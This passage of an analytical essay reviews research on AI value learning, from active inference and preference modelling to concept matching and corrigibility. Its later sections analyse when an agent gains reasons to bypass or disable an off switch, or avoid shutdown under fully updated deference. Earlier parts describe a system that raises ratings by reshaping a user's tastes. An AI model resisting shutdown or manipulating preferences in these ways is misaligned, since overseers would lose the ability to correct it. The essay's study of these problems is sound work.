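Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of such conditions in *Free-Energy Equilibria*. Their agents have limited rationality and possibly mistaken world models, and each minimises a free energy that measures how far its beliefs about the future are from its preferences. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and a free-energy equilibrium extends this idea from game theory to agents of this kind. Da Costa and colleagues hope that engineers could design artificial agents that move the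 groups around them towards such an equilibrium, which they describe as a state in which every member's well-being is as high as possible.

That description seems too optimistic. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium between selfish players is for both to defect. Each does as well as it can given the other's choice, but gets 1 point when it would have got 3 if both had cooperated. If free-energy equilibria extend Nash equilibria, they should include bad outcomes like this one. Hyland and colleagues allow for such outcomes, since they study cooperation by comparing equilibria with what agents would do if they minimised their free energy jointly.

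Later results support the distinction. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) simulates repeated games in which each agent keeps separate beliefs about each of the others. The expected free energy of the whole group was not necessarily as low as it could be, even though each agent was minimising its own. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) defines a free energy for the group and proves that the points where it settles correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. This connects the two theories more firmly, but a Nash equilibrium can still be bad for every agent in it.

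The outlook is better if all the agents have the same preferences. Da Costa and colleagues cite simulations in which populations came to share one generative model, perhaps over evolutionary time, so that each agent's goal was also the group's. However, the agents have to prefer the same outcome, not just have similar preferences. Two people who each want the last cup of coffee for themselves have similar preferences but want different outcomes. In Albarracin and colleagues' experiment, the agents in each selfish pair were also identical in design, and they defected in every round.

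## What does the approach assume that values are?

Researchers in this field make several assumptions about values, often without stating them. One of these assumptions can lead an agent to mistake what a person expects for what she wants. A woman who wakes in pain nine mornings out of ten expects pain but wants relief, so an agent that made this mistake would harm her.

| Assumption | Usual Bayesian value learning | Active inference |
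|---|---|---|
| Wanting is a kind of expecting | No | In some versions |
| A person has one coherent set of preferences | Yes | Usually |
| Preferences stay fixed | Usually | Usually, though some agents learn theirs |
| Values are preferences | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement on science and ethics brings agreement on goals | No | Some supporters argue this |

These assumptions come from the hypotheses that the designer lets the learner consider. Bayes' rule doesn't require them, so the designer could in principle replace them.

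### Is wanting a kind of expecting?

If an agent acts only to avoid surprise, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in the room would surprise it. People and most animals don't do this, and the dark-room problem is to explain why without giving the agent a separate desire for something outside the room.

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) debates this as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its sensations. A dark room minimises *H*(*s*), the entropy of the sensations alone, but the theory concerns *H*(*s* | *m*), the average surprise under the agent's model *m*. If the model gives light a probability of 0.9 in any hour, an hour of light has a surprise of 0.11 nats and an hour of darkness has 2.30,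 so the agent leaves. An animal that evolved in caves would expect darkness and stay.

Thornton objects that this answer could explain any behaviour. He imagines four camera robots at a football match that all minimise surprise and differ only in how they assign probabilities. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another does nothing, and a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag to look at. The fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

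Friston replies that evolution selects among competing models and keeps those with the lowest average surprise in their surroundings. This is reasonable for animals, but a robot did not evolve. Its designer still has to decide what should count as surprising for it, which amounts to choosing its preferences.

The agent also has to keep expecting light despite evidence of darkness. If it started with a count of 9 for light and 1 for darkness, and updated them in the ordinary way, then after 80 hours in the dark it would expect darkness with probability 0.9 and have no reason to leave. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, accept this and argue that brains make "optimistic predictions". During a famine, a person's brain keeps predicting adequate blood sugar, and the person looks for food to make the prediction come true.

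In their account, the effect of a prediction depends on its precision, the weight the brain gives it relative to the evidence. A person acts to make a very precise prediction come true, but revises a less precise one to fit the evidence. A hunger striker temporarily gives political expectations more precision than bodily ones. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz, and then finds she isn't that good at maths, revises the prediction, and what was a goal becomes an ordinary belief. Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, defends the general view that desires are webs of prior beliefs, so a single construct can be both a belief and a desire.

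Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reply that nobody can tell which predictions are optimistic without already knowing what the person wants. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation, while another optimist might predict a feast with friends. They also point to predictions that people hope will turn out false. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash or ask friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions worked as desires, her expectation would make her drink more.

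Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, make a related point about direction of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas a desire is a reason to change the world, so one state can't be both at once. In the predictive account, someone reaching for a mug predicts that her hand is already there, and her brain gives less weight to sensory evidence that it isn't. But people monitor their hands as they reach, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues add that people with addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it.

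*What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) argues that the proposed solutions either fit the evidence badly or require an impractical amount of computation. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) explains a later version of Klein's argument with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". A person must hold this prediction firmly enough to act on it, even after hours without a drink, yet drop it as soon as she learns that the tap water is contaminated. To behave sensibly, she would need a prediction with an almost endless list of exceptions. If she had desires separate from her predictions, she could just stop wanting tap water.

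A single clear case of someone expecting one thing and wanting another is enough to refute a theory that treats desire as just one more prediction. Recent defenders have added more structure. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, give priority to certain predictions, which they call "first priors". Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, treats desire as an inference from how the agent's feelings are changing to how much precision to give its plans.

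Most working active inference agents avoid the problem by scoring plans against a separate preference prior. Junker and colleagues conclude that this prior does everything a desire does. But an agent that learns its preferences by counting outcomes comes to prefer whatever it expects, so its preferences are no longer separate from its expectations.

An engineer can therefore build an active inference agent without assuming that wanting something means expecting it, but Da Costa and colleagues' proposal for alignment relies on that assumption.

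### Does a person have one set of preferences?

A learner that separates beliefs from preferences usually still assumes that each person has one coherent set of preferences. Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, doubts this. Kulveit, who acknowledges having no formal training in neuroscience, suggests as a best guess that a mind contains many predictive parts. Each part tracks something, such as hunger or social status, predicts a desirable level for it, and creates a need to act when the actual level differs. The interaction of these parts produces the person's decisions, which may not maximise any utility function.

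For example, suppose three parts of a woman's mind rank her options for the evening, and she does whatever two of the three favour.

| What the part tracks | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Swim | Book | Television |
| Curiosity | Book | Television | Swim |
| Comfort | Television | Swim | Book |

A woman who is offered two options at a time might always choose swimming over a book, a book over television, and television over swimming. No reward function can rank the options in a cycle like this. If a learner that models her as noisily rational were shown each choice equally often, its best fit would give all three options the same value. It would infer that she is indifferent among them, even though she always makes the same choice from each pair.

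Asking her doesn't settle what she wants, because the result depends on the order of the questions. An assistant that first offers a swim or a book, and then offers the winner against television, will conclude that she wants television. If it starts with a book or television, and then offers the winner against a swim, it will conclude that she wants to swim. The assistant can get any of the three answers by choosing the order. Kulveit warns that an AI system could choose its questions this way to give some parts of a mind more influence than others.

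Kulveit also warns against listening only to the conscious part of a person that explains their behaviour to others. That part may mostly follow social rules, so a machine would learn society's norms instead of what the person wants. Much of what someone wants may also depend on their simulations of other people, in which case a learner might do better to observe a whole group than one member.

A commenter on Kulveit's post replied that a mind made of several agents, each with its own utility function, would be good news, because one could look for a fair compromise between them. That could work for the woman's evenings if the learner had the three rankings, but it has only her choices, and a different set of agents could produce the same choices. The commenter also noted that the argument about divided minds doesn't depend on predictive processing. This seems right, so the problem affects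 Bayesian value learning in general.

Whether a single reward function is good enough probably depends on the task. Kulveit expects people to be fairly consistent when they trade stocks for money, and much less consistent when they trade off money, free time and friendship. A single reward function may therefore be good enough for a driving assistant but not for an agent that manages someone's life.

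### Do preferences stay the same?

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that preferences come in layers, change over time, and form partly through interaction, including with AI. Their four layers are immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The layers can conflict, as when someone works longer hours to support a family and then hardly sees them. Even asking about a preference can change it. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same.

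Kanwal and Tran represent this by making preferences part of the changing state of the world:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here *x* is the state of the person's surroundings, θ is her preferences and *b* is her beliefs. The AI system takes action *a*, and *m* describes how it presents information and asks questions. Most value learning treats θ as constant. Bayesian inference can track changing preferences without much difficulty. But the system's own action now affects θ, so a system that tries to satisfy her preferences can also do so by changing them.

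Suppose a music service tries to maximise the total of a listener's ratings over 100 evenings. She rates its jazz at 6 and its pop at 2, but after 20 evenings of pop she would come to rate pop at 9. Playing only jazz would total 600 points, and playing only pop would total 20 × 2 + 80 × 9 = 760, so the service plays pop, even though 100 evenings of it are worth only 200 points by her original taste. The service's model of her may be perfectly accurate, and a better model would only help it find such opportunities to raise her ratings by changing her taste.

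There is good evidence that digital systems can influence people in this way, at least a little. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. The experiment doesn't show that a value learner would discover the strategy by itself, but the incentive to use it follows from the arithmetic.

Deciding which of the listener's tastes should count is harder. Kanwal and Tran discuss a cautious rule from earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every preference the person might have. Inaction always passes this test, so a system following the rule would often do nothing.

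In their own proposal, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence people and set limits on how. One limit is that the person should endorse what happened in hindsight. The music service would pass this test alone, because by the hundredth evening the listener loves pop. They also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences. That would restrain the service, but a strict limit would equally restrain a tutor who gets a bored pupil to enjoy maths. Someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. The proposal is a mathematical sketch and has not been tested as a system.

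Active inference doesn't remove this incentive, because an agent that measures harm as surprise could lower its measure of harm by persuading the woman in pain to expect more pain.

### Are values preferences at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are the right target for alignment. They describe a "preferentist" approach, which models people as roughly maximising a utility function, treats maximising expected utility as the standard of rationality, and defines alignment as satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

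Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values. For example, a tenant might turn down a cheap flat because the landlord was cruel to the previous tenant. The word "cruel" both describes what the landlord did and condemns it, and philosophers call such concepts "thick". A learner that records only the tenant's ranking of the flats can't predict whether she would take this one under a new owner. If it had learned what she considers cruel, it could make a good guess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that machines should learn such concepts as inputs to people's decisions.

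They also object that a single utility function puts everything on one scale. Many people could not name a sum of money that would make up for losing a friend, and there may be no correct figure for a learner to find. One alternative is to give each option a range of utilities, which leaves some pairs of options unranked.

Their main proposal is to align AI systems with standards that suit each system's social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For example, an exam-marking system that satisfied students' preferences would give everyone full marks, because every student prefers a high mark. A good examiner instead follows the standards of the job. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant.

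A defender of preferences could answer that these standards are also preferences, about how examiners ought to behave. This objection has some merit, since people would presumably draw on what they want when they negotiate. But a student can want a high mark while judging that she deserves a low one, and a learner that fits one reward function to both would misunderstand her. The proposal's greater weakness is that it depends on people reaching agreement, which they may not do. A machine would also still have to infer the standards from what people say and do, and would face many of the same ambiguities.

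This criticism is about what machines should learn, and it doesn't rule out using Bayesian methods to learn it. *Beyond Preference Alignment*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Zhi-Xuan, covers work on agents that use Bayesian inference to learn social norms as rules.

Most alignment researchers have not adopted a richer account of values. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The review builds on Zhi-Xuan's critique and covers influential papers, so it is evidence of how common the habit is, but not of how much harm it does. A July brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (2026) attributes the same assumption to most AI systems deployed at scale, but it adds little independent support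 because it cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for the claim.

### Would agreement about the world bring agreement on goals?

In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile*, Leventov (2023) argues that researchers pay too much attention to goals. An active inference agent's goals are just some of the states it predicts when it compares plans, and it may abandon them at the next step. Another agent's goals are therefore facts about what it predicts and plans, and a good theory of mind could discover them like any other facts.

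Leventov divides a world model into methodology, science and facts, with ethics as part of methodology. If people and AI systems agreed on all three, they should arrive at the same plans, and agreement on goals would follow. Leventov thinks that without such agreement it is futile to give a machine a goal such as making people happy, because the result depends on the machine's model of what happiness is and which ways of producing it are ethical. This warning is sensible, but the claim that shared models would produce shared goals is much more doubtful.

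One commenter asked what would happen if someone cloned an agent and put both copies in a place with enough resources for only one. The copies would have the same methods, science and facts but still have to compete. Leventov accepted this as a valid caveat.

The claim is also doubtful when nothing is scarce. Two heating controllers could have identical models of the heater, the room and the thermometer, but if one prefers warmth and the other prefers cold, one will turn the heater on and the other will turn it off. Leventov could reply that their preferences are also part of the model, under ethics. But then agreement on goals has to come from shared ethics. Shared science isn't enough, since two biologists can agree on what an experiment will do to a mouse and still disagree about whether to carry it out.

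## Can the agent's concepts match the things people care about?

Two biologists who disagree about an experiment on a mouse both understand what it is for a mouse to be in pain. An artificial agent that learns its own world model may have no variable for the mouse's pain, and then it can't represent what they disagree about.

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this difficulty affects most of what people value. A woman may want her friend to be happy or a forest to be healthy, but she can't observe either directly. She sees a smile or green leaves, and infers happiness or health as latent variables in her model of the world. She wants her friend to actually be happy, whether or not she ever finds out, so an agent that only made him look happy would not give her what she wants.

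In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in an obscure country, which appears in the pictures only if a news broadcast shows the mass graves. The person ranks a world low if the pictures show the graves but doesn't notice the other genocides, so the AI learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news. The AI could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but then the person would have to predict each action's consequences and might lack the concepts to do so, just as someone in the Middle Ages could not have ranked plans for genetic engineering.

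The pointers problem is to find which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. Sometimes there are none, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. A learner that adopts the person's model will inherit its errors, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about. Wentworth is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree". Examining one tree helps you predict what other trees are like, so even an alien could discover the pattern.

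### Shortcuts that nobody noticed

A learner whose concepts differ from a person's can misjudge that person's values even in a very simple world. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery's courtyard only by walking through unlocked buildings, but she thinks of every building as an obstacle, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows the doors are unlocked wrongly concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

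A simulation of this used three small grids. The walker could reach their favourite goal without shortcuts on only one grid, so a walker who ignored the shortcuts went to the other goal on the remaining two. A standard learner confidently inferred the wrong favourite, while a learner that also inferred whether the walker understood the shortcuts got it right. Of 100 human participants, 70% also got it right, compared with at least 98% in three easier scenarios.

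People's judgements correlated more strongly with the second learner's (0.970) than with the standard learner's (0.757). The comparison used only four scenarios, and the instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the shortcuts. The second learner also started with both ways of seeing the grid among its hypotheses. A learner that lacks a concept the person uses has a misspecified model and can't infer the right explanation.

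### When a better model removes the goal

An agent that improves its model of the world can lose the variables its goal depends on. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose a designer gives an agent a model based on classical physics and defines its goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not contain atoms as separate objects, in which case the agent can no longer evaluate its goal.

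de Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into the old model and value it accordingly:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

Here φ gives the probability that the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *s*′. An algorithm chooses φ and a map in the other direction so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions about actions and observations as accurately as possible.

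In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The last column of the table shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing in the third cell.

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
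|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal transfers well, but the other one is ambiguous. In the old corridor, the third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor these are different cells, and the map sends the agent to the one near the right end. A designer who meant the cell two steps from the left end would get the wrong result, and neither model contains the information needed to correct it.

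de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. One could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. But de Blanc rejects this because the agent might then manipulate its inputs. An active inference agent faces the same choice, since a preference prior over hidden states stops working when the states change, and one over observations invites the trick with the lamp and the thermometer.

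### Searching for better variables

A designer who can't list the right variables in advance can let the agent search for them. In Bayesian structure learning, the agent compares models by their evidence, as in the sprinkler example, and treats the variables and their causal links as further unknowns. The logarithm of the evidence is accuracy minus complexity:

$$\ln P(d) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(\eta \mid d)}\big[\ln P(d \mid \eta)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}} - \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[P(\eta \mid d)\,\|\,P(\eta)\big]}_{\text{complexity}}$$

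Here *d* is the data and η is everything the agent has to infer. Adding a variable raises the evidence only if it improves accuracy by more than it increases complexity.

Suppose a care robot records whether an old man smiles when someone visits. One model assumes that every visit has the same unknown chance of producing a smile. Another assumes one unknown chance for his daughter's visits and a separate one for salesmen's visits. With uniform priors over these chances, the evidence for the two models compares as follows.

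| Smiles at his daughter | Smiles at salesmen | Model with more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 visits | 3 of 10 visits | Two kinds of visit, by 18 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 visits | 6 of 10 visits | One kind, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 visits | 8 of 10 visits | One kind, by 2.4 to 1 |
| 80 of 100 visits | 80 of 100 visits | One kind, by about 7 to 1 |

If he is polite and smiles at everyone equally often, the robot will learn to treat his daughter and the salesmen alike, and more data of this kind will make it more confident.

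The search is also very large. Three variables allow 25 causal networks, four allow 543, and ten allow more than four billion billion. Da Costa and colleagues add that several structures may fit equally well even with unlimited data, so they recommend that an agent keep more than one.

Bayesian model reduction makes part of the search cheaper. The agent fits one large model and then calculates how much evidence a simpler version would have had, without fitting it separately:

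$$\frac{P_{\text{simple}}(d)}{P_{\text{full}}(d)} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{full}}(\eta \mid d)}\left[\frac{P_{\text{simple}}(\eta)}{P_{\text{full}}(\eta)}\right]$$

For example, suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the weather affects the man's smiles, and the data lower that probability to 0.1. A simpler model assumes from the start that the weather has no effect, which doubles the prior probability of "no effect" from 0.5 to 1. Its evidence relative to the original model is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the robot should drop the weather from its model.

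Model reduction only removes variables, so it can't add ones the model lacks. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) instead start from nothing and grow the model, adding a new element only when the causes of earlier observations can't explain the latest observation.

Da Costa and colleagues suggest narrowing the search with "core knowledge", the expectations about the world that human infants seem to be born with. These cover objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other people's mental states. For example, infants expect agents, but not objects, to affect one another at a distance, so Da Costa and colleagues say that if two things seem to interact at a distance, at least one is certainly an agent. This is too strong, since magnets and automatic doors would count as agents, so a learner should be able to revise such rules. But core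 knowledge could help with values in particular, because people care a great deal about agents and their mental states, and a learner that starts with these concepts doesn't have to discover them from pixels.

### What AXIOM learned

*AXIOM* (2025) puts several of these ideas into practice with an agent that learns simple arcade games from the pixels on the screen. The agent's model has a built-in assumption that the screen contains objects, each with a position, colour and shape. One part of the model groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third learns simple patterns of motion, such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth learns to predict which pattern an object will follow, based on nearby objects and the agent's actions.

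AXIOM adds a new category when none of its existing ones explains an observation well enough. Every 500 frames, it also tries merging similar categories, and keeps a merger if it improves a score based on predictions of reward and motion. Merging lets it generalise from a few events. After losing points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, it can learn that it loses points wherever the ball hits the bottom.

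The researchers compared AXIOM with BBF and DreamerV3, two leading deep reinforcement learning agents, on ten games. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs for six of the games.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 |
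| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 |

AXIOM had the best average on six of the ten games and tied for best on two. It did worse than both BBF and DreamerV3 on Drive and Cross, although the researchers describe it as at least on par in every game. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Merging helped a lot on Gold and Hunt but hurt on Cross, where the researchers think merging too early discouraged exploration.

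These results are good evidence that suitable built-in concepts speed up learning. However, the researchers designed the games with single-coloured objects that suit AXIOM's assumptions, and the rival systems improved with longer training. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through one game, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they moved, whereas most people would recognise without help that a red ball had turned blue. AXIOM did much better once the researchers had set it up to identify recoloured objects by shape.

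AXIOM also never has to work out what anyone wants in these games, because it receives its reward as an input and learns what predicts it. The objects it models have positions and colours but no beliefs or feelings. Da Costa and colleagues cite AXIOM as a sign that parts of their alignment proposal are practical. That seems fair for learning the structure of a simple world, but the games don't test whether an agent can learn the structure of another agent's model.

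### Would different minds find the same variables?

If any good learner would arrive at roughly the same concepts, the pointers problem would be much easier. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that this happens under certain conditions. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

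$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \approx 0 \quad \text{and} \quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \approx 0 \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that Λ explains everything the two parts have in common. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either part alone with hardly any uncertainty, *H*, remaining. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container meets both conditions. Measuring any sizeable region reveals the temperature, and once you know it, measuring one region gives you almost no further information about a distant one.

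By the theorem, if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's latent variables also explain everything the two parts have in common, Bob could calculate her variable from his. This is because Alice's variable is information that both parts share, and Bob's variables capture all such information. Conversely, Alice can be sure of a match only if each part reveals her variable, because Bob might use *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> as his latent variable. When the conditions hold approximately, Bob's remaining uncertainty about Alice's variable is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy.

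A friend's happiness may not meet these conditions. Suppose he is equally likely to be happy or unhappy, and 80% of his messages are cheerful when he is happy but only 20% when he isn't. One message leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about his mood. If the two parts of the world are single messages, the theorem limits Bob's uncertainty to 1.44 bits, which is useless because the mood contains only 1 bit of information. If his friend's mood stays the same over 50 messages, the two parts can be batches of 25. Each batch leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty, and the limit falls below 0.01. The theorem could therefore guarantee a match for lasting contentment but not for a passing mood.

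Some things people care about leave hardly any trace. Wentworth gives the example of hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily. Nothing we can observe reveals whether this is true, so the theorem can't guarantee that another agent will have a matching variable.

The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is also hard to meet. *Condensation and relevance* gives scientific instrument readings as an example of what agents might agree on. But an AI that predicts the world much better than people do will often disagree with them, and this is when an ontological crisis is most likely. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that Bob's model contains the information. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

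A related theory called condensation covers models with many latent variables, each affecting different observations. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) explains that the variables in two models may not match one to one. For instance, two reasonable models of a random walk can divide the path at different points, so that recovering a single variable in one model takes a few variables from the other. A picture of a tree raises a similar difficulty, because information about its overall shape overlaps with information about its branches. Eisenstat also wants less artificial examples where variables do match closely.

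Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, doubts that minds should converge. People who follow the same public controversy may see a safety risk, a civil-rights issue or an economic opportunity, because each retains only the information needed for their own questions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires each agent to explain everything the two parts of the world have in common. People with limited attention rarely do that, so the theorem may not apply to them. Takahashi proposes that alignment should aim for "processability, not agreement", meaning AI should translate between different models and show what each translation loses. This is a sensible goal for public debate, but the proposal is theoretical, and an agent that has to act would still need to decide whose concepts to use.

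### Does good prediction favour what people value?

The care robot merged the daughter's visits with the salesmen's because it recorded only smiles. If it also noticed that the old man saves his daughter a chair and complains about the salesmen after they leave, the distinction would improve its predictions and the evidence would favour keeping it. A learner that has to predict people therefore has a reason to acquire their concepts, even concepts such as ghosts, which correspond to nothing in the world. This is probably the best reason to expect that a model with high evidence will include the variables people value.

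But the man's behaviour depends on who he thinks is there. If a caller imitated his daughter's voice convincingly, he would be just as pleased, so a robot can predict his reactions using only a variable for "he thinks it is his daughter". A robot trying to please him could then use the imitation. To avoid this, it would need a separate variable for whether the caller really is his daughter, and would have to learn that he cares about this one. It could learn this from his anger on discovering a trick, but not from his ordinary reactions to calls.

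A designer could also let the agent's goals influence which variables it keeps. Friston and colleagues retain the parts of a model that lead to rewarded states and avoid penalized ones, and AXIOM uses reward when it merges categories. This protects variables that matter to the goal even if they add little to prediction overall. However, the designer has to specify the reward first, and any mistake in it will carry over into the agent's concepts. For example, if the old man's robot were rewarded for smiles, it would still have no reason to distinguish his daughter from a salesman.

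## Does uncertainty about values keep an agent open to correction?

If a care robot learns the wrong thing about an old man, he needs to be able to correct it or switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop him, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Some researchers hope a robot that is unsure what he wants would let him switch it off, since his reaching for the switch is evidence about what he wants. They call an agent that accepts correction and shutdown "corrigible".

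### Assistance games

"Assistance game" is now the usual name for what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which the robot works for a reward that only the human knows. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if the robot weren't there. In an assistance game, the human gains when the robot understands her, so she has a reason to teach it.

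In their example, a woman makes two items of office supplies, and a robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 random reward functions, robots also learned more from demonstrations chosen to teach than from expert demonstrations.

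### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The table shows the value the robot expects from each option.

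| Chance the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a reliable human | Defer to a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |

With a 0.6 chance, deferring to a reliable human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. In general, the robot's incentive to defer is

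$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(U)\,U\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

Here *U* is the action's value to her and π(*U*) is the probability that she allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if she is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it learns. When it is 99% sure the action is good, deferring to a reliable human gains only 0.2 points. If she errs 5% of the time, the robot expects deferring to lose 0.5 points when she blocks good actions and gain only 0.19 when she blocks bad ones, so it acts alone. With these payoffs and this error rate, it stops deferring once the chance that the action is good exceeds about 97.4%. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool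 shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

A robot that has no idea what people want can't choose anything useful to propose, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that added uncertainty reduces the robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, which suggests the problem will be worse for more capable systems. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

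*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proved that an agent may have reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human if the two have different information. Suppose an assistant has either a robust program that works on every computer or a fragile one that ruins old computers. Only the assistant knows which program it has, and only the user knows how old her computer is. If the assistant always asks before installing, a user with an old computer will sensibly refuse. They do better on average if the assistant asks only when its program is fragile and installs the robust one without asking. The assistant would have no reason to skip asking if it could tell her which program it had.

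### Why learning can remove the reason to defer

In the off-switch game, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the robot in the first row could find out whether the action is good by watching people for a while, but would lose 0.1 points by doing so. Its expected score would then be 5.9 points, compared with 5.3 if it deferred to the human who errs 5% of the time.

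In the essay *updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, makes a general version of this objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. He argues that a robot defers because it thinks people's decisions reflect values it doesn't yet know. But if their behaviour reflects their values, the robot can learn those values by observing people. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and because it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down in the meantime.

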